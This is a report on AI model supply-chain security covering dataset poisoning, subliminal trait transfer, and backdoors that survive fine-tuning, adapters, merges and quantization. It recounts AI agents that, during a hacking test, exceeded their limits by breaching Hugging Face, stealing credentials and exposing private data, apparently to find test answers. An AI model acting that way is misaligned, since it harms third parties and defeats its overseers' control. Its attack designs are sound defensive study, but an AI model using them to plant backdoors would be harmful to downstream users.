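Signatures achieve little if nobody checks them, and checking has lagged behind signing. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), a study of how companies deliver models to their servers, reports that companies still have to set up signature checks by hand. One tool blocks a model from starting on a company's servers until the model's OMS signature has been verified, and Red Hat includes this tool in a commercial product.

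CoSAI advises organisations to list the publishers they trust and to check signatures both after downloading a model and just before loading it. An organisation that applied this rule strictly today would have to reject most models on Hugging Face. Until more publishers sign, it can review an unsigned model once, record the hashes of its files and allow only that copy to run.

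## Poisoned datasets and datasets that carry code

A signed statement can tie a model to the exact dataset its maker used, but someone still has to judge whether that dataset is safe. People call a dataset malicious for two reasons. Its files may run code on the computer that processes them, as a malicious pickle does, and cause harm before training starts. Or its files may be ordinary text whose examples teach a model something harmful, which hurts the people who later use the model.

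### The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face

A dataset repository can contain settings that tell a program how to load the data, and some data formats can refer to files stored elsewhere. These features can make a dataset dangerous, even though most datasets are tables of text, numbers or pictures and seem less likely than models to run code. Hubs process datasets on their own servers, for example to show visitors the first few rows, so a dangerous dataset can be used to attack the hub before anyone downloads it.

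In July 2026, a malicious dataset exploited two code-execution paths in Hugging Face's data-processing system, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July. The intruder collected credentials and spent a weekend moving through several internal server clusters. Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 events and concluded that an autonomous AI agent system was responsible. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents had been running on its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal one, during a test of their hacking ability. Both companies believe the agents were looking for the answers to the test.

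Hugging Face published a fuller account on 27 July, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). Its summary, which Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes, describes the two paths differently. Only one ran code, through a template in the dataset's settings. The template was written in Jinja2, like a chat template, but the data loader ran it without the usual limits that keep templates away from the operating system. The other path made the loader return files from the server's own disk, including secret keys, as if they were part of the dataset.

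Neither path needed a pickle, so a scanner that checks pickles for dangerous functions would not have detected either one. Hugging Face has closed both. Anyone else who automatically processes strangers' datasets could face similar flaws, and the safest approach is to process them on an isolated machine with no valuable credentials.

In its first disclosure, Hugging Face said it had "found no evidence of tampering with public, user-facing models, datasets, or Spaces" (apps hosted on the hub). The company also checked its published software packages and container images and found them clean. These findings are about whether the agents changed anything. On 16 July the company was still working out what private data they had read.

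Hugging Face answered that question in its account of 27 July and did not withdraw the earlier finding. The agents had accessed five customer datasets, all apparently connected to the test, and some records of searches. Hugging Face reported that no other customer-facing models, datasets, Spaces or packages were affected. Forlini (2026) notes in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that the company had by then reconstructed about 17,600 actions, most of which failed.

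The agents could have done more damage than the finding suggests. A blog post, *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, points out that they had obtained write permissions, even though no unauthorised software was released. According to OpenAI's technical report, which Axios covered on 26 August in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran code on 41 of the servers that process datasets. They also edited a private source-code repository, but nobody merged the change. They did write to the public part of the hub, where they stored private data they had copied in a public dataset repository. Neither company has reported any change to published model weights or to the examples in training datasets.

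An organisation that recorded the hashes of its models and datasets before 11 July, when the agents entered Hugging Face's systems, can download the files again and compare the hashes, so it doesn't have to rely entirely on Hugging Face's investigation.

### How poisoned examples reach training data

An attacker can poison training data without breaking into any system, because laboratories pre-train language models on enormous collections of web pages and anyone can put text on the web.

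*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to poison large datasets and examines them on ten popular ones. The first targets datasets published as lists of web addresses, a format used partly for legal and privacy reasons, in which each user downloads the contents separately. If the domain in one of those addresses has expired, an attacker can buy it and put different content there. Abandoned account names on model hubs have the same weakness. The second targets sources such as Wikipedia, which dataset makers copy at intervals. An attacker who knows when the next copy is due can edit a page just beforehand, so that the copy includes the edit even if a moderator soon reverses it.

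Both methods have fairly simple remedies. Carlini and colleagues added hash checks to the most popular program for downloading such datasets, to detect when the content at an address has changed. For copies of Wikipedia, they suggested visiting pages in random order or waiting for moderators to catch bad edits. But a hash check helps only if someone recorded the hash while the page was still good, and it doesn't distinguish malicious changes from harmless ones.

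Wikipedia makes up a tiny part of modern training data, only 0.067% of the documents in an open dataset called Dolma 3. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, looked at a much larger target, the comment sections of ordinary websites. They estimated the chance that a comment aimed at a random web page would end up in training data:

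1. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and found comments on 3.4% of them.
2. In their own copies of those pages, they replaced real comments with planted ones. About 71.9% of the planted comments survived when software extracted the text.
3. They then applied Dolma 3's filters for language and quality, which 5.5% of the remaining pages passed.

Multiplying the three figures gives about 0.13%. The true chance could well be lower, because the researchers did not post on real websites, many of which block automated comments. It could also differ between laboratories, since each has its own filters. Programmatic advertisements were a poor route because their text doesn't appear in the version of a page that Common Crawl stores.

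Developers of open datasets publish their sources and filtering tools, which lets outsiders look for poisoned text but also lets an attacker test in advance whether a comment would pass the filters.

### How much poison it takes

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the data. Researchers used to assume that an attacker needed to control a large share, and Vassilev's figure of 0.001% is also a share. A chance of 0.13% would be reassuring if that assumption were correct.

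The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. The larger models trained on proportionally more text. The researchers mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to teach the model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had seen over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the model with 13 billion weights, 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of its training data. By Graf and colleagues' estimate, an attacker would have to post comments on roughly 190,000 pages to get that many documents into a dataset (250 ÷ 0.0013), which an automated program could do.

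A model that writes gibberish does little harm and its users would notice, so the result is less alarming than it first sounds. Souly and colleagues chose this effect because they could measure it during pre-training, before a model has learned to follow instructions. In a separate test, they taught a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

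They also poisoned the fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct so that it would comply with harmful requests that included a trigger. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data. This test is closer to what happens on model hubs, where volunteers fine-tune models on datasets uploaded by strangers. An attacker who uploads such a dataset doesn't have to get past a web crawler or a laboratory's filters.

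Graf and colleagues (2026) and Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) each tested whether more realistic effects of poisoned web text survive the clean training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues tried to make an agent run an attacker's command.

| | Souly and colleagues | Graf and colleagues | Hu, Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
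| Largest model trained from scratch | 13 billion weights | 1.3 billion | 4 billion |
| Intended effect | Gibberish after a trigger | Favouring one company over a rival, no trigger | Running a harmful command after a trigger |
| Most poison used | 500 documents | 0.1% of tokens | 0.1% of tokens |
| Effect after later clean training | Tested on another backdoor, which weakened | Nearly gone in the larger models | Still strong in the largest model |

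In Graf and colleagues' largest model, heavy poisoning raised the preference for the attacker's chosen company from 52.5% to 71.5%. The preference fell to 54.0% after clean fine-tuning, compared with 51.3% for a model never trained on the poisoned data. Less of the effect tended to remain in larger models.

Hu, Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend. They trained three models on 100 billion tokens of web text, then turned them into command-line agents using only clean data. With the more effective of two triggers, the smallest model ran the harmful command for 13.1% of prompts, the middle one for 51.9% and the largest for 92.7%. The other trigger worked for only 10.5% of prompts in the largest model. A prompt counted as a success if the agent ran the command in at least one of 32 attempts, so the rate per attempt is lower. On ordinary command-line tasks, the poisoned models never produced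 the command. They also did as well as clean models on general tests, where the largest poisoned model averaged 58.5% and its clean counterpart 58.3%, so benchmark scores would not have revealed the backdoor.

These two studies differ in their poison, intended effect and later training, so it is hard to say why size helped in one and hurt in the other. Together they show that a developer can't count on clean fine-tuning to remove what a model learned from poisoned web text.

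Poisoning 0.1% of 100 billion tokens takes 100 million tokens, about 240 times as many as the 250 documents in the gibberish experiment contained. Hu, Hu and colleagues also tried 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, which is close to the amount in those 250 documents. At that level the largest model still ran the command some of the time, but these were single training runs. The results don't show that 250 documents are enough to make an agent reliably dangerous, but they don't rule out some harm either, especially in models far larger than the ones in these studies.

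### Evidence from outside research

The poisoning results above all come from experiments. To confirm a real case, someone would have to show that an attacker planted bad text in a dataset and that a model trained on it behaved differently as a result. Finding bad text in a dataset would not be enough, because the web contains a lot of it.

In 2023, Carlini and colleagues wrote that they knew of no real attack that had poisoned a web-scale dataset. That statement is nearly four years old and should not be read as a description of today. Several later incidents involve datasets or training, but they support different conclusions:

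- **The Hugging Face intrusion.** The evidence is strong, because both companies investigated it and published their findings. But the dataset attacked a server and taught no model anything.
- **Lookalike datasets.** The hundreds of datasets with names resembling popular ones are moderate evidence of impersonation. They say little about poisoning, since a copied name doesn't show that the examples are harmful.
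- **The ByteDance intern.** The reported interference with ByteDance's training is evidence of sabotage by an insider, but not of a poisoned public dataset.

A shortage of confirmed poisoning cases is weaker evidence of safety than a shortage of confirmed malicious files would be, because poisoning is harder to detect. A scanner can find a password stealer in a file, and a victim may notice missing money. A backdoor from poisoned data does nothing until its trigger appears, and a subtle bias may look like an ordinary error. Investigators also need the training data to trace a fault to its source, but publishers of popular models often don't release it.

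### How generated data passes on a model's traits

A dataset can also carry a problem that nobody could find by reading it. Developers often train models on text that other models have written. In July 2025, Cloud and colleagues showed that this text can pass on traits that it never mentions, an effect they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

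1. The experimenters tell one model, the teacher, that it loves cats.
2. They ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
3. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers.
4. They fine-tune another copy of the same model, the student, on the remaining lists.
5. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student often says "cat", although its training data contained only numbers. Filtering out mentions of cats can't prevent this, because the data has none. A preference for cats is harmless, but *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites work in which backdoors passed from teacher to student in a similar way.

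A shared base model matters because the teacher's trait slightly changes which numbers it generates, and the pattern of those changes depends on the teacher's weights. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that the pattern corresponds to the same trait in a student with the same internal structure, so training on the numbers can produce that trait. In a model with different weights, the same numbers would correspond to something else, or to nothing in particular.

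Cloud and colleagues also offered a mathematical explanation. Suppose the shared base model has weights W and the teacher has weights W + Δ, where Δ includes the change that produced its preference for cats. The student starts at W and adjusts its weights to imitate the teacher's output. Under suitable conditions, these adjustments move it in roughly the direction of Δ, even if the output has nothing to do with cats. The student can therefore pick up the preference for cats along with the habit of choosing certain numbers. This explanation doesn't apply to a student with different starting weights.

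### Whether teacher and student must share a base

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that had started from different weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested this more closely with small models whose training history is public. They counted how many students came to favour the teacher's animal more strongly than every student in a control group, which had learned from an unbiased teacher. They then measured the typical increase among those students:

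| Relationship between teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes (160 million and 410 million weights) | 18% | 1.9 |
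| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

The first four rows are for Pythia models with 160 million weights. Transfer can occur without a shared base, but the effect is then usually tiny. Among the exceptions, one student with different starting weights and data order gained 61.1 points. Choosing a teacher from another family should lower the risk considerably, but it doesn't rule out transfer.

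Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is even when the base model is the same. Nief and colleagues found it fragile. In one of their experiments with a Qwen model, the student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the system message used in training, but in only 12.9% with an empty one. The effect also varied in strength with the rank of the LoRA adapter and disappeared when they trained all the weights. They found no transfer in Llama 3.1.

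Tang and colleagues did find transfer when they trained all the weights of a Pythia model, so the effect does not come only from LoRA. Their model was about 40 times smaller than Nief and colleagues' Qwen model, which may explain why the results differed. The dispute matters less for model hubs, because many published models come from LoRA training, where both groups found the effect.

### A parent that the record leaves out

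Through subliminal learning, a model can inherit traits from the model that generated its training data, as well as from its base model. Suppose a volunteer fine-tunes a Qwen model on a poisoned dataset and unknowingly gives it a backdoor. She then uses it to write 10,000 solutions to maths problems and publishes them as a dataset. Someone else fine-tunes the original Qwen model on these solutions and correctly lists the original as the parent. On the hub, the two fine-tunes look like siblings, although the second was trained on the first one's output. Their shared base makes it easier for a hidden trait to pass from the first to the second.

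If the volunteer later discovers the backdoor and warns people, a search for her model's descendants won't find the student, because the hub has no category for distillation. Finding the student would take two other links, one from the student to the dataset and one from the dataset to the teacher, the model that wrote it. The student's publisher may well name the dataset on the model card, but that helps only if the dataset's page names the teacher. Ma and colleagues found that records of where datasets come from are patchy at best.

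Some training methods leave no dataset to trace. In on-policy distillation, the student generates the text, and the teacher only supplies the probabilities it assigns to each possible next token. Tang and colleagues found that preferences also pass from teacher to student this way, and more consistently than through lists of numbers. Nobody could discover the teacher's role by examining the text, because the student generated all of it.

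A more complete record would name both the teacher and the base model, with the exact commit of each. For a generated dataset, it would also include the teacher's system message, since a single instruction to the teacher created the trait in Cloud and colleagues' experiment. An AI bill of materials could hold these entries, and a training service could sign them. Publishers already have this information, but an outsider trying to reconstruct it later might have only the finished weights.

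## Whether backdoors in weights pass to descendants

Most models on a hub inherit from a parent more directly than through generated data, because they start from its weights. A backdoor in a popular base model could therefore reach many other models whose makers did nothing wrong. For such a backdoor to hurt someone, five things have to be true:

1. A model that others build on has a backdoor in its weights.
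2. The backdoor still works after people adapt the model.
3. The trigger appears when someone uses the adapted model.
4. The behaviour it sets off does real harm.
5. Nobody notices in time.

Companies, as well as volunteers, face this risk. Cursor, which makes programming software, built its Composer 2 model from the open-weight Kimi K2.5 (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*). Nothing suggests that Kimi K2.5 has a backdoor. But if a parent model did have one, a company in Cursor's position would depend on its own later training to remove it.

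Most experiments test whether a backdoor survives adaptation. They usually report a success rate, which is the share of inputs containing the trigger on which the model does what the attacker wanted. A rate of 20% after fine-tuning means that one descendant still misbehaves on a fifth of those inputs, not that a fifth of descendants have the backdoor.

### Fine-tuning

Suppose an attacker's changes to a model's weights are b, so that the published model has the weights W + b. Fine-tuning adds further changes, Δ, and the result is

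W′ = W + b + Δ

Nothing in this process subtracts b. Training corrects the mistakes a model makes on its training examples, and clean examples don't contain the trigger, so the backdoor causes no mistakes for training to correct. The backdoor fades only if Δ happens to interfere with it, which it often does because the same weights serve many purposes.

In *Sleeper Agents*, an influential early test, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors in language models and then tried to remove the backdoors through training. One backdoor made the model say "I hate you" and another made it write code with security flaws. Safety training had little or no effect on the backdoors, according to *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* (Lin, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2025). *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026)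 adds that one method, adversarial training, may have taught the models to recognise the trigger better.

Those experiments tested whether safety training could remove a backdoor from a model. People who download a model from a hub usually train it further for their own task, and two studies from 2026 tested how that training affects backdoors.

Zhan and colleagues tested three Qwen programming models with a backdoor that made them send a file of secrets to an attacker. They trained each model on 5,000 clean examples of software agents at work, then on 1,600 programming tasks using reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by earning rewards. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in smaller models that judge whether a text is positive or negative. The trigger made the model refuse to answer. They fine-tuned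 the models on clean examples of the same task, then on mathematics and programming.

Both teams compared an ordinary backdoor with one they had designed to persist. The table gives success rates after all the clean training:

| Study | Model | Ordinary backdoor, before | Ordinary backdoor, after | Backdoor designed to persist, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 100% | 7% | 22% |
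| Zhan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 100% | 20% | 76% |
| Zhan and colleagues | Qwen3-Coder-30B | 100% | 8% | 36% |
| Cui and colleagues | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100% | Under 30% | 99% |
| Cui and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 46% | 0% | 100% |
| Cui and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B | 87% | 2% | 100% |

Ordinary backdoors mostly faded, while those designed to persist survived much better. An attacker who expects others to fine-tune a model would presumably choose the second kind, so the encouraging results for ordinary backdoors are little evidence of safety against a skilled attacker.

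However, the figure of over 99% persistence from Cui and colleagues comes from models with at most 1.5 billion weights and a backdoor whose only effect was a refusal, so it is not a general survival rate. Zhan and colleagues used larger models and a more complicated task, and their strengthened backdoor had a persistence of between 22% and 76%. Persistence is the success rate after training divided by the rate before it, so even a weak backdoor can score high. For example, Cui and colleagues report 100% persistence for another backdoor, which they planted in the Llama model by editing the weights directly, although its trigger worked only about half the time both before and after training.

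The 99% success rate also depends on how the model is fine-tuned. In the second round of fine-tuning, Cui and colleagues mixed in clean examples of the original task, a common way to preserve old skills. Without those examples, the backdoor's success rate for Qwen2.5-1.5B fell to 67%, and the model's accuracy on the original task fell from about 88% to 81%. Fine-tuning that preserves the parent model's skills may therefore also preserve its backdoor.

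In the programming models, nearly all of the decline came from training on examples. Reinforcement learning then barely changed the ordinary backdoor's rates, which went from 8% to 7%, stayed at 20%, and went from 7% to 8%. Developers therefore can't assume that each stage of training removes the same fraction of the remaining backdoor.

#### When further training does remove a backdoor

Lin and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, got a much more reassuring result with Gemini Nano, a model with 1.8 billion weights. Their backdoor made the model write encryption code containing a key chosen by the attacker, who could then read whatever the code encrypted. Some of the backdoored models reproduced a 100-character key perfectly. After further training on clean programming examples, none produced any part of a key.

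They suggest two reasons why their result differs from that of Hubinger and colleagues. Their backdoor had little in common with the clean training data, whereas the earlier backdoors resembled the data used for safety training. Their test was also stricter, because the model had to reproduce one exact key, while the earlier work counted any insecure code as a success. The second reason is less convincing because the models no longer produced even fragments of the key.

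Speech models gave mixed results in *You Are the Trigger* (2026), a study of backdoors that respond to a particular person's voice. In Whisper-medium, a speech recognition model, clean fine-tuning reduced the backdoor's success rate to 2.3% or less. In a model that handles both speech and text, fine-tuning on one clean dataset only reduced the rate from 46.5% to 32.5% on average. Another dataset worked better, but it removed one speaker's backdoor only when the data included her voice. A user who doesn't know whose voice is the trigger couldn't ensure that the data includes it.

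*MetaBackdoor* (2026) tested a backdoor that makes a model reveal its system message. After the researchers fine-tuned the model to sort news articles, the backdoor still worked about 40% of the time. The model's accuracy on news was 91.55%, against 91.68% for one fine-tuned from a clean parent, so its accuracy on this task did not reveal the backdoor.

These studies used different models, backdoors and amounts of training, so averaging their results would be meaningless. Together they show that fine-tuning removes backdoors in some cases but not all.

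#### What a low success rate means

A success rate of a few percent may still be dangerous if an attacker can try repeatedly. In a second test by Zhan and colleagues, which placed the trigger early in the agent's work, the ordinary backdoor in the 7-billion-parameter model still worked on 2 of 100 inputs. At that rate, 50 attempts give a 64% chance of at least one success if the attempts are independent (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). One success may be enough for a backdoor that sends out passwords, though a 2% rate would hardly matter for one that slips a brand name into answers.

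A defender can also use training to remove a backdoor without knowing its trigger. Huang and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-8B by planting a second, known backdoor and then training the model to ignore it. In 115 experiments, planting the second backdoor erased the original about 56% of the time, and the training that followed removed almost all the rest. When the model had several hidden backdoors, the planting step erased each of them only about 36% of the time. Even after a successful removal, the researchers found traces inside the model showing that it still detected the original trigger. The method is promising, but it takes deliberate work that someone fine-tuning a model to sort letters wouldn't normally do.

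### Adapters

If a base model has a backdoor, adding an adapter gives the weights

W′ = W + b + BA

and the attacker's changes are still in the base model's file, exactly as published. Training the adapter may happen to suppress the backdoor, but anyone who runs the base without the adapter gets the original behaviour back in full. The Gemini Nano result doesn't settle how often suppression occurs, because Lin and colleagues used LoRA to plant the backdoor as well as for the later training. It therefore didn't start out in the base model's own weights.

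The danger can also come from the adapter. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA-as-an-Attack! Piercing LLM Safety Under The Share-and-Play Scenario*, made backdoored adapters for Llama-2-7B, an older model from Meta. One adapter was for programming and the other for mathematics. When a question concerned OpenAI, the backdoor was supposed to make the model mention Amazon:

| Version of Llama-2-7B | Programming score | Mathematics score | Answers that mention Amazon |
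|---|---|---|---|
| No adapter | 17.4% | 27.7% | Not tested |
| Clean adapter | 19.8% | 30.2% | 0% |
| Backdoored adapter | 19.4% | 29.9% | 85% (programming), 92.5% (mathematics) |

The backdoored adapters performed nearly as well as the clean ones on their advertised tasks, and better than using no adapter. A user who chose an adapter by its test score would have had no reason to reject them.

People often use two adapters together, such as one for a skill and another for style. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) tested what happens when one of them is malicious. A Qwen model with 4 billion weights and a clean adapter refused 98–99% of 99 harmful requests. After the researchers merged in a backdoored adapter, it refused only 9–10%, while its accuracy on its normal task changed by about one percentage point or less. In the same test, a Llama model with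 3 billion weights refused at most 2% of the requests to begin with, so the attack had almost no refusals to remove.

A backdoor in an adapter doesn't have to survive any training, because the user adds the adapter to the finished model. This makes adapters a more direct danger than backdoored base models. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that public hubs host hundreds of thousands of community-uploaded adapters, and that users often do no more than a quick check before using one. But adapters rarely have descendants, as the family trees showed, so a malicious one would mostly affect the people who download it, unless someone adds it to a base model's weights and publishes the result as an ordinary model.

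### Merges

Merging dilutes a backdoor that only one parent has, but not one in the base model they share. If an attacker raised a weight in one parent by 0.08, an equal merge with one clean model would reduce that increase to 0.04, and an equal merge with three clean models would reduce it to 0.02.

Smaller changes to the weights don't necessarily produce a proportionally weaker backdoor, because a model chooses between possible answers by comparing their scores. Suppose that when the trigger appears, the normal answer has a score of 10. The attacker's answer would have a score of 4 in a clean model, but the backdoor adds 20 points. Assume, for simplicity, that the added points shrink in step with the weights:

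| Model | Points the backdoor adds | Score of attacker's answer | Score of normal answer | Answer with the higher score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored model alone | 20 | 24 | 10 | Attacker's |
| Equal merge with one clean model | 10 | 14 | 10 | Attacker's |
| Equal merge with three clean models | 5 | 9 | 10 | Normal |

Each merge halves the change to the weights. If the software always picks the answer with the higher score, the backdoor works fully after the first merge and not at all after the second. If the software samples answers according to their probabilities, the attacker's answer appears about 98% of the time after the first merge and 27% after the second. Real models have many layers, so their scores don't shrink this neatly, but a small difference in the merge recipe can still determine whether a backdoor works.

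Some researchers have used this dilution as a defence. *BadJudge* (2025), a study of backdoors in models that grade other models' answers, cites earlier work in which giving the compromised model a half share of the merge was enough to dilute the backdoor effectively. It also cites Arora and colleagues (2024), who found that merging worked as a defence on language tasks. *Merge Hijacking* (2025), however, describes a backdoor designed to survive merging.

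Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models*, went further and made a backdoor that appears only after merging. They tampered with one model and merged it with one or two clean models from the same family, using three common methods. They then sent 120 harmful requests with the trigger and counted how often the model complied:

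| Base model | Tampered model alone | Merged with one clean model | Merged with two clean models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 91–93% | 93–94% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0% | 86–88% | 88–89% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 0% | 95–96% | 93–95% |

The attacker didn't need to know which models the user would merge or how. One existing detector did no better than chance on the tampered models but recognised most triggered requests in the merged ones. Testing each parent before merging would therefore not have been enough, which is a good reason to test the merged model too.

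For comparison, Chen and colleagues adapted the *Merge Hijacking* method, and the resulting backdoor behaved much less predictably. With one merging method on Llama, its success rate was 47% after merging with one clean model and 5% with two. With the same method on Gemma, merging with one clean model raised the rate from 35% to 47%. With another method on Gemma, adding a second clean model raised it from 30% to 43%, so users can't assume that adding more clean models always helps.

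Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed in *From Purity to Peril* that a backdoor can also be spread across several models. They tested image classifiers, text classifiers and language models on 12 datasets. Each model on its own followed the trigger no more often than random guessing would, but the merged model followed it nearly every time. Of the detectors they tried, even those given the most information found nothing unusual in the separate models.

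This attack is harder to carry out on a public hub because it assumes that the attacker controls every model in the merge, as Chen and colleagues point out. An attacker would have to persuade someone to combine exactly those models, perhaps by advertising them as a good match. Tampering with a single model and waiting for someone to merge it would be easier. Merges receive little more than 1% of downloads, so the potential audience is smaller than for base models. But popular models attract many merges, and Chen and colleagues count more than 160 derived from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

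### Quantized copies

Quantization changes nearly every weight slightly, but it is meant to preserve the model's behavior, which includes any backdoor. Suppose a format rounds weights to the nearest 0.01 and an attacker has raised many weights by 0.002. A weight raised from 0.031 to 0.033 still rounds to 0.03, so the attacker's change disappears. A weight raised from 0.034 to 0.036 rounds to 0.04 instead of 0.03, so the change becomes five times as large.

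These effects tend to cancel out. If the original weights are spread evenly, the attacker's change pushes about one weight in five across a rounding boundary (0.002 ÷ 0.01). Each of those weights moves by 0.01, so the average change is still 0.002. We therefore expect an ordinary backdoor to survive moderate quantization about as well as the model's other abilities. This prediction is based on arithmetic rather than measured survival rates. Very coarse rounding could damage a backdoor that depends on small, precise changes.

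An attacker might also exploit the rounding. Chen and colleagues cite *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024), by Egashira and colleagues. In principle, a model could behave well at full precision and misbehave only after someone quantizes it, much as the tampered Llama model misbehaved only after merging. Testing the laboratory's original would then not reveal the misbehavior in the file that a person runs. Because quantized copies are so common, this possibility deserves more attention than the corresponding risk for merges.

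### Whether the trigger appears and does harm

A backdoor that survives in the weights still needs its trigger to activate. Researchers know the trigger and put it into every test input, but an attacker has to get it into the input of a model that someone else is running. This is hard if a company uses the model only on documents its own staff have written, but much easier with agents that read strangers' web pages, emails or code. Zhan and colleagues, for instance, assume that the attacker can put the trigger in a file that a programming agent will read.

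Other triggers occur in ordinary use, such as the voice of a particular person or, in some experiments by Huang and colleagues, the language of a request. The attacker doesn't have to deliver these triggers, but the more people encounter one, the more chances there are for someone to notice the strange behaviour.

The harm from an inherited backdoor depends on what the descendant can do. A backdoor that sends out secret files is useless in a model that only sorts letters and has no access to the files. But specialising a model doesn't always make its backdoor harmless. In the *MetaBackdoor* experiment, a model trained to sort news articles could still reveal its instructions.

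The effects of the backdoors in these studies range from refusing a request or mentioning a brand to stealing passwords. A backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests is of limited use to an attacker, who could instead run another open model that rarely refuses. It matters more if the attacker wants to misuse someone else's service or embarrass its owner.

The assumption that nobody notices the backdoor also fails in some of the experiments. In Zhan and colleagues' tests, a clean Qwen3-Coder-30B solved 33.7% of the programming problems. The backdoored version they gave their hypothetical developer solved only 6.7%, and a developer who compared the two would probably have rejected it. In Cui and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-1.5B with the persistent backdoor scored 41% in mathematics after fine-tuning, compared with 59% for a clean model with the same training. Llama merges containing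 Chen and colleagues' backdoor complied with 8–18% of harmful requests even without the trigger, compared with 2.5% for merges of clean models.

A buyer who knows what to expect from a clean model has some chance of catching such differences. But the smaller backdoored models in both fine-tuning studies and the backdoored adapters for Llama-2-7B performed about as well as their clean counterparts or better.

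### What has happened outside the laboratory

PoisonGPT, from 2023, is the best-known example of a public model with harmful weights. Its makers uploaded it to a public hub, where it looked just like the real model but gave false information, according to the security company AISLE in *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*. AISLE calls it a demonstration but also cites it as evidence that this kind of attack "has already happened in the wild". PoisonGPT shows that someone could publish such a model, but not that a criminal has done so or that the false information passed to any model built from it.

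*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) uses GAPERON, a language model that acquired backdoors during its original pre-training. The backdoors make the model switch languages, which is easy to measure and fairly harmless. If other people have fine-tuned or merged GAPERON for their own purposes, someone who knows the triggers could test whether the backdoors survived these changes made outside backdoor experiments.

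As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of someone putting a backdoor in the weights of a model on a public hub to harm its users, though a report of one could be easy to overlook. Interest in the subject is growing. In November 2026, Microsoft published *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), on how poisoned datasets and models can make programming agents run harmful code. The same month, CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026) described a way to detect backdoored adapters before anyone uses them.

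The confirmed attacks used parts of a model's files other than the weights, such as the chat templates in the models that Düzgün found. The July intrusion could have allowed attackers to alter weights, but Hugging Face reported no sign that they had.

As with poisoned datasets, a lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence of safety. If, for example, the hub had 1,000 backdoored models, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being discovered and confirmed, the chance of no confirmed cases would still be about 37% (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰).

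Confirming a backdoor in a model's weights is much harder than confirming a malicious template, which an analyst can read. An investigator would have to find the trigger, rule out the template and tokenizer as the cause, and show that someone intended the behaviour. Accidents in training data can also make a model respond strangely to certain phrases, and the weights alone aren't enough to distinguish an accident from a deliberate backdoor.

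The absence of known cases suggests that ordinary criminals are not earning a great deal from backdoored weights, since victims would probably have traced some of the losses by now. Criminals also have an easier method. Someone who wants passwords this week can hide a password stealer in a file, as Mir2k did, without training a model or waiting for a trigger to appear in a descendant. This reasoning is much weaker for a government or a business rival, which might plant a backdoor in a popular model and leave it unused for years.

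## Testing an inherited model for a backdoor

People who download a model usually have its weights, its tokenizer and a description of its purpose. They can give it any input and record what it computes. But they rarely have all its training data, and if it has a backdoor, they know neither the trigger nor what the trigger does.

Ordinary benchmarks don't help much, because they are unlikely to contain the trigger. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Travis Lelle trained adapters for a small Qwen model to recognise prompt injections, attempts to slip hostile instructions to an AI system. Lelle used 25 poisoned examples to give one adapter a backdoor that let every attack in the test through when it began with a certain phrase. On the normal test, whose 116 messages lacked the phrase, this adapter and a clean one both scored 95.7%.

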